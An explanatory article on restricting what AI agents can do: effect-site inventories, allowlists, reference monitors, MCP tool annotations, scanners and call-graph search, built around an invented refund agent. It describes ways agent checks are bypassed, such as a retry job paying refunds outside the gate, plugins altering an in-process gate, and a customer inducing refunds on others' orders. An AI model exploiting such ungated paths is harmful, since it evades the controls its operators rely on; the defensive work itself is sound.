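# Limiting which actions an AI system can take: side-effect inventories, allowlists and denylists, and finding every path to an effect in code

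## How a model's output becomes an action

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model choose steps to take on someone's behalf. A language model produces text in reply to text, so developers connect it to tools, which are functions that read a database, send a message, pay out money or start another program. These functions act on real files and accounts, so a bad choice can do real damage. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case observed with Claude 4.5 Haiku. A user asked an agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an old one, and then to publish the project on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Either step would have been harmless alone, but the file held a private key, so doing both would publish the key.

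Developers can train the model to choose better actions, and they can also limit which actions the surrounding program will carry out, whatever the model chooses. Setting such limits is an old problem in computer security, and much of its vocabulary dates from the 1970s.

### One refund, step by step

In an invented example, an online shop runs a customer-support agent written in Python. The agent has three tools. `look_up_order` returns an order's details, `issue_refund` pays a customer back, and `send_email` sends a customer an email. A customer reports that her kettle arrived broken and asks for her 40 dollars back.

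The ordinary program around the model, called the harness, sends the model her message together with the name, purpose and arguments of each tool. The model replies with text. In the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* documents for the company's Claude models, the part that matters would look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_01",
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "input": { "order_id": "A-1042", "amount": 40 }
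}
```

No money has moved at this point, and none would move if the harness only printed this block on a screen. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

Ordinary software then carries out the request. The harness parses the block, extracts the name and arguments, finds the Python function with that name and calls it. The function calls a payment library, which composes a web request. To send it, the library makes a system call, which is a program's request for a service from the operating system. The operating system sends the bytes over the network, and a server at the payment company moves the money. The harness then wraps the function's return value in a result block with the same `id`, adds it to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. If the model's next reply contains another tool request, the harness repeats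 these steps; otherwise the loop ends. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle for that company's models, where the code also runs on the application's side.

A side effect, or effect for short, is a change or transmission outside the program's own memory, such as a file write, a network request, a payment or a new process. (Adam and colleagues also count file reads, since a later network request can send out the data a tool has read.) The harness, the tool function or a library produced every effect in the refund. This makes the subject tractable, because people and programs can read the code that would carry out a request, even though nobody can tell from a model's weights what it will request next week.

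Developers can check a tool's code for side effects only if they have access to it. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the developer receives only a record of what ran and what it returned. Other tools run on third-party servers, often through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting AI applications to separate programs that offer tools. Adam and colleagues count thousands of these servers, some of them proprietary, and note that clients have little information about them beyond written descriptions.

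A developer who wants to stop a bad refund can intervene at several levels of this chain. A check at a higher level has more information to judge by, but there are more ways around it. The tool request clearly identifies a refund of 40 dollars on order A-1042, but most of that meaning is lost by the time of the system call. Adam and colleagues give the example of `write`, a single system call used to save a file, send data over a network connection or pass data to another process. A check on system calls is harder to avoid, because code can reach the network without a tool request but can hardly do so without a system call.

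### The support agent's six effect sites

An effect site is a place in the code that produces a side effect. The support agent has six, all shown in a condensed version of the program. Reading the order table and adding to the retry queue are not effects, because both are stored in the program's own memory. The count also excludes communication between the harness and the model provider.

```python
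def look_up_order(order_id):
    metrics.send("lookup", order_id)         # site 3: network request
    return ORDERS[order_id]

def issue_refund(order_id, amount):
    gate.check("refund", order_id, amount)
    try:
        payments.refund(order_id, amount)    # site 1: payment
    except payments.Unavailable:
        retry_queue.append((order_id, amount))

def send_email(to, body, order_id):
    subprocess.run(["make_pdf", order_id])   # site 4: new process
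    gate.check("email", to)
    mailer.send(to, body, "receipt.pdf")     # site 2: email

def nightly_retry():                         # a timer starts this
    while retry_queue:
        order_id, amount = retry_queue.pop()
        payments.refund(order_id, amount)    # site 5: payment

def load_plugins():                          # runs at start-up
    for name in config["plugins"]:
        importlib.import_module(name)        # site 6: any effect
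```

`gate.check` calls the gate, which decides whether a requested effect may happen. The gate starts with two rules: no refunds above 100 dollars, and no email to addresses that don't belong to a customer. If a request breaks either rule, the gate raises an error and the function stops. The gate checks only the payment at site 1 and the email at site 2.

None of the other four looks like negligence. Whoever wrote `look_up_order` thought of it as a read-only tool, and the metrics call at site 3 was there for the engineering team's dashboard. Adam and colleagues built a similar case, a file-writing tool whose description mentions the file but omits a request that reports each use to a metrics service. At site 4, `send_email` starts a separate program to turn the receipt into a PDF. It does this before it checks with the gate, so the program runs even when the gate then refuses the email.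 Site 5 exists because payment services have outages. `issue_refund` queues failed refunds, and a nightly job retries them. Site 6 loads plugins named in a configuration file. Importing a Python module runs its top-level code, so this one line can produce any effect that a plugin's author wrote into that code.

Restricting this program raises three questions. The first is what the program can do, and the six sites are the answer if the list is complete. The second is what the shop should permit it to do. That is a policy question, so reading the code cannot settle whether 100 dollars is the right ceiling. The third is whether the restriction covers every route to an effect. In the support agent it does not, because site 5 pays out refunds without going through the gate, even if the ceiling is sensible and the gate applies it correctly.

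The last question is the hardest to answer with a yes. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) observed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, and that proving it requires showing that every possible threat has been anticipated. Testing cannot provide that proof. Anderson (1972) considered the teams that the military hired to break into its own systems in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report on the security of United States Air Force computers. A team that gets in has found a flaw, but if it fails, Anderson wrote, all anyone can say is that the security state of the system is unknown.

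### What a gate has to satisfy

Anderson's report also supplied the standard account of what a gate must be. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that some of them would write hostile programs. Anderson proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of authorised uses. The mechanism had to meet three requirements:

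- it must be tamper-proof;
- it must always be invoked;
- it must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

Anderson added to the second requirement that if a system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus, and they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. In the support agent's case, if the shop decides that its nightly job can safely skip the gate, the job and everything that can add an entry to its queue become part of the gate.

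Anderson applied the requirements to a commercial machine of the day, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which was a kind of reference monitor. But user programs relied on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Even if the operating system itself was considered the monitor, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and several teams had already broken into it.

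A gate that is a Python function inside the agent's own process has much the same problem. Python lets code in a process replace functions elsewhere in that process, so a plugin that arrives through site 6 can alter the gate, even if the gate is only forty lines long and easy to check. To call the gate tamper-proof, the shop would have to vouch for every plugin and library the process loads, which is no longer a small amount of code to verify. This is the main argument for putting at least part of the gate outside the process, for instance in a sandbox, which is a restriction the operating system enforces on a running program.

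Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protection mechanisms three years after Anderson's report. Three of those principles recur throughout the later literature on restricting programs.

Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder applied this to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. The support agent goes wrong in two of these phases, since site 6 runs at start-up and site 5 is a recovery routine. They also distrusted any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. The retry queue is such a scheme, though probably not by design. Its refunds passed the gate once, in the afternoon, so if the shop lowers the ceiling to 50 dollars at six o'clock, the nightly job will still pay an 80-dollar refund already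 in the queue.

Least privilege means that every program and user has only the permissions its job needs. This limits the damage an error can cause. It also shortens the investigation, since fewer programs could have misused a given permission.

Under fail-safe defaults, a system denies access unless there is a reason to permit it. An allowlist follows this principle because it permits only what it names; a denylist does not, because it permits everything except what it names. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that mistakes are easier to notice under fail-safe defaults. An error in a mechanism that grants permission tends to block something legitimate, and somebody soon complains, whereas an error in a mechanism that works by exclusion tends to allow something it should refuse, which can go unnoticed as long as everyone behaves normally.

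In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) considered least privilege a staple of security practice but listed complete mediation among the principles that had "failed to thrive".

### Whose permission the code uses

The payment library needs a secret key to move the shop's money, and that key sits in the memory of the agent's process. The metrics library and every plugin run in the same process, so any of them could use the key. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this ambient authority, meaning authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares it to a building without keys, where doors open automatically for anyone allowed through. When a program on a Unix system opens a file, it presents no credential for that file, and the request succeeds or fails depending on which account the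 program runs under. The paper notes that systems of this type usually attach permissions to whole accounts and do not distinguish between programs running under the same account. Such systems also do not distinguish `issue_refund` from a plugin inside the same process.

Ambient authority can lead to failures even when no code is hostile. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to any file in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and the billing records were lost.

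Hardy concluded that the compiler had both its own authority and the user's, but no way to state which one it was using for a given write. The term "confused deputy" now covers any program that someone can induce to use its own permission for a purpose it was never meant to serve. Hardy also noticed that the fault was hard to find. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong when somebody granted the compiler a new permission. To discover this, the staff would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

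Patching the rules for opening files did not help much. Each new permission created security holes in programs that had been secure, and each new restriction broke legitimate programs. The condition for opening a file eventually contained fourteen logical operators. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a resource and carry the permission to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

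The support agent is the same kind of deputy. A customer is entitled to refunds only on her own orders, but the shop's payment key works for every order. If she writes that order A-1043 also arrived broken, the model may well request the refund even if that order belongs to a stranger. The 40-dollar amount will pass the gate, and the payment will go through on the shop's authority. A mistyped digit in an honest request would have the same result.

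Tracing an action to the person who authorized it gets harder when the instruction and the action are far apart. Adam and colleagues say it may be difficult to establish whose authority is behind an action when a user tells an agent to read her email and carry out the tasks in it, or when an agent stores instructions in memory for later. They conclude that systems will have to track this authority reliably. The retry queue at site 5 stores an order number and an amount, but not who requested the refund. A check before the nightly payment could enforce the ceiling, but it could not verify that the order belonged to the customer who requested the refund.

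## Building an inventory of everything the system can do

The list of six sites in the support agent is already a rough inventory, but it doesn't include which key each site uses or whom to ask before changing the nightly job. An execution surface inventory records that information for every effect site, and somebody updates it as the code changes. The term has no standard definition. *Module execution_surface*, part of the documentation for the open-source scanner agentshield, uses it only for what the scanner can find in source code: commands, file and network operations, dynamically executed code and access to environment variables. People who set policy from an inventory need more information than that.

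### What one row records

Each row describes one effect site. It gives the category of the effect, the entry points from which running code can reach the site, and the arguments that the model can influence. It names the credential the call uses and any check that comes before it, and it records whether anyone can reverse the effect. The remaining fields name an owner, who answers for the site, and explain how somebody established the row, for instance by reading the code, running a scanner or watching the program at work. With invented owners, the support agent's table looks like this:

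| Effect site | Category | Entry points | Arguments the model can influence | Credential | Existing check | Reversible? | Owner | How established |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `payments.refund` in `issue_refund` | payment | `issue_refund` tool | order, amount | payment key | gate: 100-dollar ceiling | no | payments team | read the code |
| 2. `mailer.send` | message | `send_email` tool | recipient, body, order on the receipt | mail account | gate: recipient is a customer | no | support team | read the code |
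| 3. `metrics.send` | network request | `look_up_order` tool | order | metrics token | none | no | engineering team | read the code |
| 4. `subprocess.run` | new process | `send_email` tool | order | the agent's whole operating-system account | none before it runs | unknown | support team | read the call, not `make_pdf` |
| 5. `payments.refund` in `nightly_retry` | payment | nightly timer, using a queue that `issue_refund` fills | order, amount | payment key | none at the time of payment | no, and may pay twice | nobody | read the code |
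| 6. `import_module` | any | start-up | none found | every key in the process | none | unknown | platform team | read the line, not the plugins |

Sorting the table by credential is a quick way to find problems. Two rows use the payment key but only one has a check, and a reader can see this without understanding how the retry queue works. Each cell marked "unknown" is also useful because it shows what someone still needs to investigate, for example by reading the source of `make_pdf`.

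A row can become wrong even if nobody changes the line of code it describes. For example, no tool can alter the plugin list today. If the shop later adds a tool that writes files, the model may be able to influence the configuration file, and therefore which plugins site 6 loads at the next start.

Published tools categorize effects differently. agentshield sorts them by mechanism, so a refund would be a network operation. kiff-scan, a scanner for agents written in Python, sorts them by consequence, with categories such as money movement, data loss, and secrets and identity. Recording both is useful because the shop needs the consequence to decide on a rule and the mechanism to work out where it can enforce that rule.

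*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which describes an agent that investigates intrusions into cloud systems, is a good model for the credential column. The paper lists the cloud permissions each tool requires, and each tool runs under a separate role with only those permissions, so the list also sets a limit on what each tool can do. In the support agent, all six sites share one process, so the column records what each site uses, not the most it could use.

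An inventory entry on reversibility needs more detail than a yes or no. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, separate the question of whether an action can be undone from whether it is safe to repeat. In one of their examples, a payment goes through but the acknowledgement is lost, so the program tries again and pays the invoice twice. Site 5 has this flaw. If the payment company moves the 40 dollars but its reply never arrives, the payment library may report the service as unavailable, and the nightly job will then pay the refund again. The usual remedy is to send an identifier with each refund so that the payment company can recognise a repeat. Undoing an action may also come too late. In another of their examples, a supplier acts on an offer before the sender withdraws it, and the withdrawal does not reverse what the supplier has already done.

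One row per site does not show what several effects can do together. The agent that copied a private key and then published the project took two steps, each harmless alone. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) lists the inputs, outputs and effects of each skill (a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent can load), along with how sensitive the data is and where it becomes visible. A reviewer can then see when the output of one skill could become the input of another. An inventory could do the same with one more column for the data that each site sends out.

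### Where to look

The obvious place to start is the code that registers tools with the harness, but a search of that code can easily miss tools. According to *Unsafe by Flow* (2026), MCP servers register tools in many different ways, and the support for them in Snyk Code, a commercial scanner, mainly covers simple patterns. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, measured how much a search can miss. Their rule-based extractor looked for common registration patterns and then for signs of danger, such as a destructive verb in a tool's name. They compared its output in 40 repositories with fuller lists compiled by two language models. Those lists contained 319 destructive tools, meaning tools that could delete data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. The extractor flagged 54 of them, found another 134 without flagging them, and missed the other 131.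 The code often registered the missed tools through a wrapper or generated them from a table.

A client can ask a remote MCP server for a list of its tools. The official registry of servers can't replace this request because its format has no place for tool definitions; *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) found none in 72,606 version records. Not every server replies, however. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports an attempt to connect to 400 servers drawn at random from the registry. Only 195 completed the opening exchange, while 53 required credentials and 150 failed to connect properly. A shop can at least list the tools of the servers it already uses, but the list will include only what the servers' authors chose to declare.

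A skill's author can include a list of allowed tools, which the inventory should record as a permission rather than a statement of what the skill can do. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) explains that the list approves tools in advance. In at least one major agent, it removes the confirmation prompt for those tools but leaves every other tool callable, and the approval applies in each repository that installs the skill. Reading a skill's instructions is also not enough to predict which commands will run. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) compared the commands in skill documents with those an agent ran while following them. In one set of 93 commands from 40 skills, 3.2% matched the document word for word, and 36.6% belonged to a class of command that the document did not contain. The sample was deliberately narrow, so the percentages may not hold for skills in general.

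Some effects happen without a tool request. Many coding agents let a project define hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments, such as after every file edit. Start-up scripts and plugins run before the model has produced anything. Queues and scheduled jobs are easy to miss because the code that adds the work may be far from the code that carries it out. It helps to find every program that reads from a queue or table that a tool writes to. If the agent can pass work to a sub-agent, the inventory has to include the sub-agent's effects, since the first agent can cause them.

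Telemetry is often in libraries, so the requests it makes don't appear in the tool's own code. For example, a library may send usage statistics, or an error-reporting package may send the arguments of a failed call to an outside service.

An effect can occur after the agent finishes its reply. If a chat window displays an image from a web address that the model wrote, the client requests that address and sends any data in it to the server hosting the image. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the July 2026 revision of the specification, contains less obvious cases. A server may supply web addresses for its tools' icons, and a tool's result may include links for the client to fetch. A server can also mark a parameter for the client to copy into a header of its web request, where network intermediaries can read it.

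The last place to look is outside the code, in the shop's cloud and software accounts. The payment company's settings might show that the shop's key can create payouts as well as refunds. The support agent's code never creates a payout, but a plugin with access to the key could. The shop should either remove that permission or give it its own row in the inventory.

### Declared effects and actual effects

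MCP provides four annotations for describing a tool's behaviour, which Model Context Protocol (2026) explained in a blog post in March:

- `readOnlyHint`: the tool does not modify its environment;
- `destructiveHint`: its changes may destroy something, and do not merely add to it;
- `idempotentHint`: a client can safely repeat a call with the same arguments;
- `openWorldHint`: the tool interacts with outside entities.

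If the server omits the annotations, the client should assume that the tool can modify and destroy things, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. The July specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. This is because a server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway, as the March post explains. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, had asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it cannot trust. According to the post, annotations can help a client decide when to ask for confirmation, but guarantees have to come from controls such as sandboxes and network restrictions.

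Trofimov and Novikov studied how servers use the annotations. They requested tool lists from the remote servers in the official registry and received 98,291 tools, none of which they called. About 26.0% of the tools had no annotation. One publisher supplied 45% of the tools and always filled in all four fields. Excluding that publisher, the share with no annotation rises to 47.2%. The destructive hint applies only to tools that are not marked read-only. Of all the tools, 12.9% had a destructive hint that applied, and 3.1% were marked destructive.

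Some declarations are also wrong. Yao and colleagues estimate that 5.4% of the destructive tools their extractor flagged were annotated as read-only or non-destructive and had no confirmation step on the server. Including the tools the extractor missed raises the estimate to at least 10.6%. In 39 of the 41 open-source applications and development kits they examined, though, a destructive hint did not change whether the user had to approve an ordinary call.

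Written descriptions have similar problems. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. Their program, DCIChecker, collected each tool's code and the functions it called, up to three calls deep. It then asked a language model, in two separate prompts, whether the code and the description were consistent and whether they were inconsistent. If the answers conflicted, a further prompt decided between them. Asking both questions helped a good deal. On 400 pairs that people had labelled, asking only about consistency found 47% of the mismatches, while asking only about inconsistency found all of them but raised many false alarms.

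DCIChecker flagged 1,907 tools as inconsistent, which is 9.93% of all the tools, or 11.20% of the 17,030 that had a usable description and code to compare. At least one such tool appeared on 35% of the servers. Most of the mismatches concerned the tool's purpose, and the most common kind was a described feature missing from the code. Undeclared side effects, which matter most for an inventory, were the main problem in 24.8% of the inconsistent tools. That is roughly 470 tools, or a little under 3% of those compared. This count excludes tools where an undeclared side effect accompanied a more prominent mismatch. One tool was described as converting a PDF locally, but its code uploaded the file to an outside service. Another was described as asking for the user's approval before placing an order on an exchange, but it placed the order without asking.

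The true rate of mismatches is probably somewhat higher than 11.20%. Reviewers found 5 errors among 200 tools that DCIChecker had judged consistent and 8 among 200 it had judged inconsistent. If those error rates held across all 17,030 tools, about 13% would be inconsistent, though five errors is a small number to extrapolate from. A further 2,170 tools had no description.

Even an accurate tool description may omit something a developer needs to know, such as which directories a file-reading tool should stay out of. The scanner in *My Credentials, Please* (2026) therefore compares a tool's file access with a policy inferred for that tool, and tests the tool with fake credentials. Until someone has examined the code behind a remote tool, the safest entry for its row is MCP's cautious defaults.

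### What published scanners report

Several free programs can produce a first draft of an inventory. Guarnelli describes one he wrote for TypeScript, diplomat-agent-ts, in *What I found scanning 3 AI agent codebases for unguarded tool calls*. It compares function calls with more than 40 patterns in 12 categories, including payments, emails, database writes, file deletion and calls to other agents. For each match, it looks for a check in the same function, such as input validation, a rate limit or a confirmation step. It then writes a file that lists each call with its location, the checks it has and those it lacks.

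Guarnelli ran the scanner on three open-source codebases. It found 669 calls with side effects, of which 553 (83%) had no check that the scanner could detect. The share was highest, at 94%, in the framework packages of OpenAI's agent toolkit. Guarnelli does not take this as a sign of carelessness, because a framework's checks are often in a layer that its users supply, which the scanner does not cover.

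kiff-scan starts from the tools and reports where a parameter that the model controls reaches a consequential action. For each finding it prints the function, the chain of calls and any check on the way. On a server that manages user accounts for Amazon's cloud service, it listed six tools that could delete users, create access keys or make similar changes, and found no check in any of them. It follows calls through as many as four functions, but only within one file. Its developers tested it on ten public repositories. All 11 of the findings that counted towards the score were correct, but the scanner missed another 6 dangerous actions, each time because the decisive call was in a different file. Both scanners' figures come from their own developers, and 11 findings are too few to establish how often kiff-scan raises a false alarm.

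What a scanner finds in the support agent depends heavily on its rules. Suppose kiff-scan recognises the three tools and the shop has registered `gate.check` as a check. By its documented rules, it should accept site 1, where the check comes before the payment. It should report that the check at site 4 comes too late, but with low severity because the program name is fixed. It would probably not report site 5, because `nightly_retry` takes no parameters and the model influences it through the queue.

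Each finding therefore needs review. The reviewer may discover that a check exists elsewhere and write its location in the row. The effect may also be the program's purpose. Many of the calls Guarnelli counted ran commands or deleted files in OpenClaw, an agent that people install to do these things. Some findings are mistakes. An early version of diplomat-agent-ts recorded a database deletion because the word "sandbox" contains the letters "db", and about 30% of the findings in a sample from OpenClaw were false at first.

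Even a check that a scanner recognises may be worthless. kiff-scan identifies checks by name, so it will accept a function called `authorize` that approves everything. Its documentation also notes that a permission check cannot stop the system from issuing a second refund before the first has settled. Preventing that requires checking the current state of the payment.

A scan that finds no problems proves even less than one that does. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tested a scanner on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. When the scanner read the code, it detected problems in both Python servers but in none of the seven JavaScript servers, because it could not parse JavaScript properly. It flagged all seven when the researchers ran them in a sandbox.

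### Keeping the inventory current

An inventory can go out of date even if the shop's own code stays the same. A new version of the payment library may add telemetry. Hardy's compiler became unsafe when somebody granted it a permission, and a new permission on the payment key could make the shop's system unsafe too. The MCP specification also allows a remote server's list of tools to change over time. A server that supports change notices should send one when its list changes, but only to clients that have subscribed to them.

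For code in the shop's own repository, an automatic check can run whenever a developer proposes a change. In this sketch, `scan` stands for any program that finds effect sites, and `load_rows` reads the function and the call from each row of the inventory:

```python
found = set(scan("support_agent/"))
listed = set(load_rows("inventory.yaml"))

for function, call in found - listed:
    print(f"{function}: {call} has no row in the inventory")
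for function, call in listed - found:
    print(f"{function}: {call} has a row but is not in the code")

sys.exit(1 if found != listed else 0)
```

If a developer changes the nightly job to send a text message, the check prints `nightly_retry: sms.send has no row in the inventory` and exits with an error, so the build fails until somebody adds a row. The check compares function names rather than line numbers because edits shift line numbers. A fuller version would also count repeated calls, since this one would miss a second `payments.refund` in the same function.

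The published scanner diplomat-agent-ts can write its inventory to a file that developers commit with their code, so they see new effects when they review a change. It also has an option to fail the build if a call has no check. Another published scanner, kiff-scan, returns an error by default for findings of medium severity or above when run from the command line. Its packaged version for GitHub only reports findings unless the developer sets a threshold, which gives a team time to work through existing ones.

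Neither approach covers changes outside the repository. For those, the shop can run a scheduled job that saves the versions of its dependencies, the permissions on its accounts and the tool list from each MCP server, and compares them with the previous copies. The MCP specification recommends that servers return their tools in a consistent order, which makes two lists easier to compare. However, the comparison covers only what the server declares, and its operator can replace the code behind a tool without changing the tool's name, description or annotations. The shop can avoid this by running its own copy of a version it has reviewed. Otherwise, the row for that tool should list every effect that the tool's credentials and network access allow.

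## Searching the code for paths to an effect

In the support agent, most of the effectful calls are directly inside the tool functions, so it is easy to see which tool leads to which effect. In a larger program, a tool may call a helper that calls a client class in another file, and that class sends the request. kiff-scan follows calls only within one file, so it can't connect the tool to the request. To fill in the inventory's entry-point column for such a program, a developer needs a search that follows calls from one function to the next across files.

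The method is a form of static analysis, which means that it examines code without running it. It has six steps:

1. Compile a catalogue of library calls that produce effects, and find every place where the code uses one.
2. Find the entry points.
3. Build a call graph, whose nodes are functions and whose edges show which function may call which.
4. Search the graph for a path from an entry point to each effect site.
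5. Trace whether values that the model can influence reach the arguments of the effectful call.
6. Record any check on the path.

### A catalogue of effectful calls

The support agent needs a catalogue of only five calls:

```python
CATALOGUE = {
    "payments.refund":         "payment",
    "mailer.send":             "message",
    "metrics.send":            "network request",
    "subprocess.run":          "new process (broad)",
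    "importlib.import_module": "any effect (broad)",
}
```

A search for these five calls finds all six sites, since `payments.refund` appears twice. Two of the calls belong to Python's standard library, so a published catalogue is likely to include them. The other three belong to libraries the shop chose, so somebody has to add them. *reachscan*, a free scanner for agent code, reports seven kinds of capability, including running commands, writing files, sending data over the network and importing code dynamically. Going by its documentation, it should find sites 4 and 6. But it would probably miss both refunds, because its call graph covers only the project's own code and the web request that moves the money is inside the payment library.

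He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TaintP2X*, compiled a much larger catalogue of 236 effectful functions for Python programs that use language models. *LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (2025) points out that even a long fixed list misses functions that are undocumented or specific to one framework. It proposes having a language model suggest further entries from a project's own functions, change history and documentation, and checking those suggestions against the program.

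With a catalogue in hand, it is tempting to search the code for each name as plain text. In the support agent this works, because a text search for `payments.refund` finds both refunds. It fails as soon as the code uses a different name:

```python
from payments import refund as pay_back

def compensate(order_id, amount):
    pay_back(order_id, amount)
```

No line here contains `payments.refund`. A developer who notices the import still has to search for `pay_back`, and then for calls to `compensate`, which wraps the refund. A text search also matches comments and strings, which don't run.

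A parser resolves aliases because it reads the code's structure and can translate each local name back to the imported one. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner for runaway agent loops that also follows names through local assignments, object attributes and functions that return a new object. Finding effects that are reached through wrappers requires the call graph.

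A catalogue of library calls suits this search better than a catalogue of system calls, although the latter might seem shorter and harder to evade. Almost every function in a program eventually leads to `write`, if only to log a message, so a search based on system calls would report nearly every function. Much of the code between a Python function and the system call is also compiled, so a Python analyser cannot follow it. A library-level catalogue avoids both problems, and its entries describe effects in terms that a policy can use.

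Code can bypass a library, for instance by sending a web request straight to the payment company or by starting a shell, a program that runs any command it receives. The catalogue should therefore also include general-purpose calls, such as shells, network sockets, dynamic imports and raw system calls, and flag them as broad, meaning that their effects depend on their arguments.

A single broad call can produce several kinds of effect. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) sorted the effects of the tools available to an agent in one session into ten classes. The agent could not see 100 of the tools at the start, but these added no new class because one of the visible tools was a shell. The shell alone could produce five of the ten classes, so removing the specialised tools for one of those five would not have removed the effect. These findings come from one session and one reading of the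 tools' descriptions, but they are a good reason to list a broad call under every category of effect it could produce.

A catalogue entry can also be too coarse. In *AgentFlow*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) checked by hand 100 risks their analyser had reported and judged 73 correct. In 25 of the 27 false reports, the analyser had found a real path, but the operation at the end was less dangerous than its catalogue entry implied. Thirteen of these operations only read local files, seven only read from a database, and five were calculators with restricted input. Python's `open` function can read or overwrite a file depending on its second argument, so a useful entry for `open` has to include that argument.

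### Entry points and the call graph

The condensed program shows three tool functions but not how the harness finds them. Suppose that it uses a dictionary:

```python
TOOLS = {
    "look_up_order": look_up_order,
    "issue_refund": issue_refund,
    "send_email": send_email,
}

result = TOOLS[request["name"]](**request["input"])
```

The last line of the harness calls whichever function in the dictionary matches a string in the model's output, so no line calls `issue_refund` by name. Because nobody can predict that string from the code, an analyser can treat every function in the dictionary as an entry point and assume the model may request any of them.

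Most agent frameworks have their own way of registering a tool. In Python it is often a decorator, a line such as `@function_tool` above the function definition. *reachscan* recognises the registration patterns of the main Python frameworks, but its documented patterns do not include a plain dictionary. If it finds no entry points, it labels its findings `no_entry_points`, which is better than marking everything unreachable. The shop could decorate its three functions or list them for the analyser by hand.

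Frameworks also connect agents without function calls. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a research agent has only a web-search tool, but it can hand its task to a second agent that sends email. The program declares this by passing the second agent to the first as an argument. An ordinary call graph has no edge from the research agent to the email tool, although a request to the research agent can result in an email being sent. Wang and colleagues' analyser has rules for 143 such constructs in five frameworks, and it needs new rules whenever a framework changes.

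Once the entry points are known, the analyser adds an edge for each call. A direct call to a named function is straightforward. A call such as `mailer.send(...)` is harder when `mailer` could hold different objects. Suppose the shop has two kinds of mailer, `SmtpMailer`, which sends real email, and `TestMailer`, which prints to the screen. The metrics client also has a function named `send`. The common methods of building a call graph would treat the call differently:

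- Matching by name connects it to every function named `send`, including the one in the metrics client.
- Class hierarchy analysis uses the type of the variable. If `mailer` is some kind of `Mailer`, the call can lead to either mailer but not to the metrics client.
- Rapid type analysis also drops any class that the program never creates. If only the test files create a `TestMailer`, that edge disappears when the analyser looks at the live program.
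- Points-to analysis works out which objects each variable can hold. It can drop `TestMailer` even if the live program creates one somewhere, as long as that object never reaches `mailer`.

Each method removes more false edges than the one before it, but takes more work. In the worst case, the time for a standard points-to analysis grows with the cube of the program's size. Python code often leaves out types, so an analyser may have to infer them before it can use the class hierarchy.

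A false edge leads to a false report that takes a reviewer some time to check, but a missing edge can hide an effect altogether, and every method misses some edges in practice. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* (2026) compared three established analysers, WALA, OPAL and Soot, and found that they missed different numbers of the calls that the same program made when it ran. One response is to combine several analysers. *ATLANTIS* (2025), an automated system for finding and assessing vulnerabilities, merges their results into one graph. It marks direct calls as strong edges and calls inferred by points-to analysis as weak ones, so readers can see which links in a path are uncertain.

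### The search and what it costs

A search can follow calls forward or backward. Following them forward from an entry point shows everything a tool can do, which is useful when somebody proposes a new tool. Following them backward from an effect site shows everything that can cause, say, a refund. He et al. search forward from the places where the program receives a model's output and backward from the effectful calls, keep the functions that appear in both results, and then check whether data can flow through them.

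The forward version is short. In this pseudocode, `calls` is the call graph and `sites` are the places where the code uses a call from the catalogue:

```python
def search(entry_points, calls, sites):
    came_from = {f: None for f in entry_points}
    to_visit = deque(entry_points)
    while to_visit:
        f = to_visit.popleft()
        for g in calls[f]:                # functions f may call
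            if g not in came_from:
                came_from[g] = f
                to_visit.append(g)

    for site in sites:
        if site.runs_unknown_code:
            status = "unresolved"
        elif site.function in came_from:
            status = "reachable"
        else:
            status = "no path found"
        report(site, status,
               path=walk_back(site.function, came_from),
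               model_values=trace_arguments(site),
               checks=find_checks(site))
```

The loop visits each function and each call at most once, so its running time is proportional to the number of functions plus the number of calls, or O(V + E) for a graph with V nodes and E edges. A program with 10,000 functions and 50,000 calls needs about 60,000 steps, which take a computer a fraction of a second. To learn which tools reach each site, the developer repeats the search for each tool, so three tools take three times as long.

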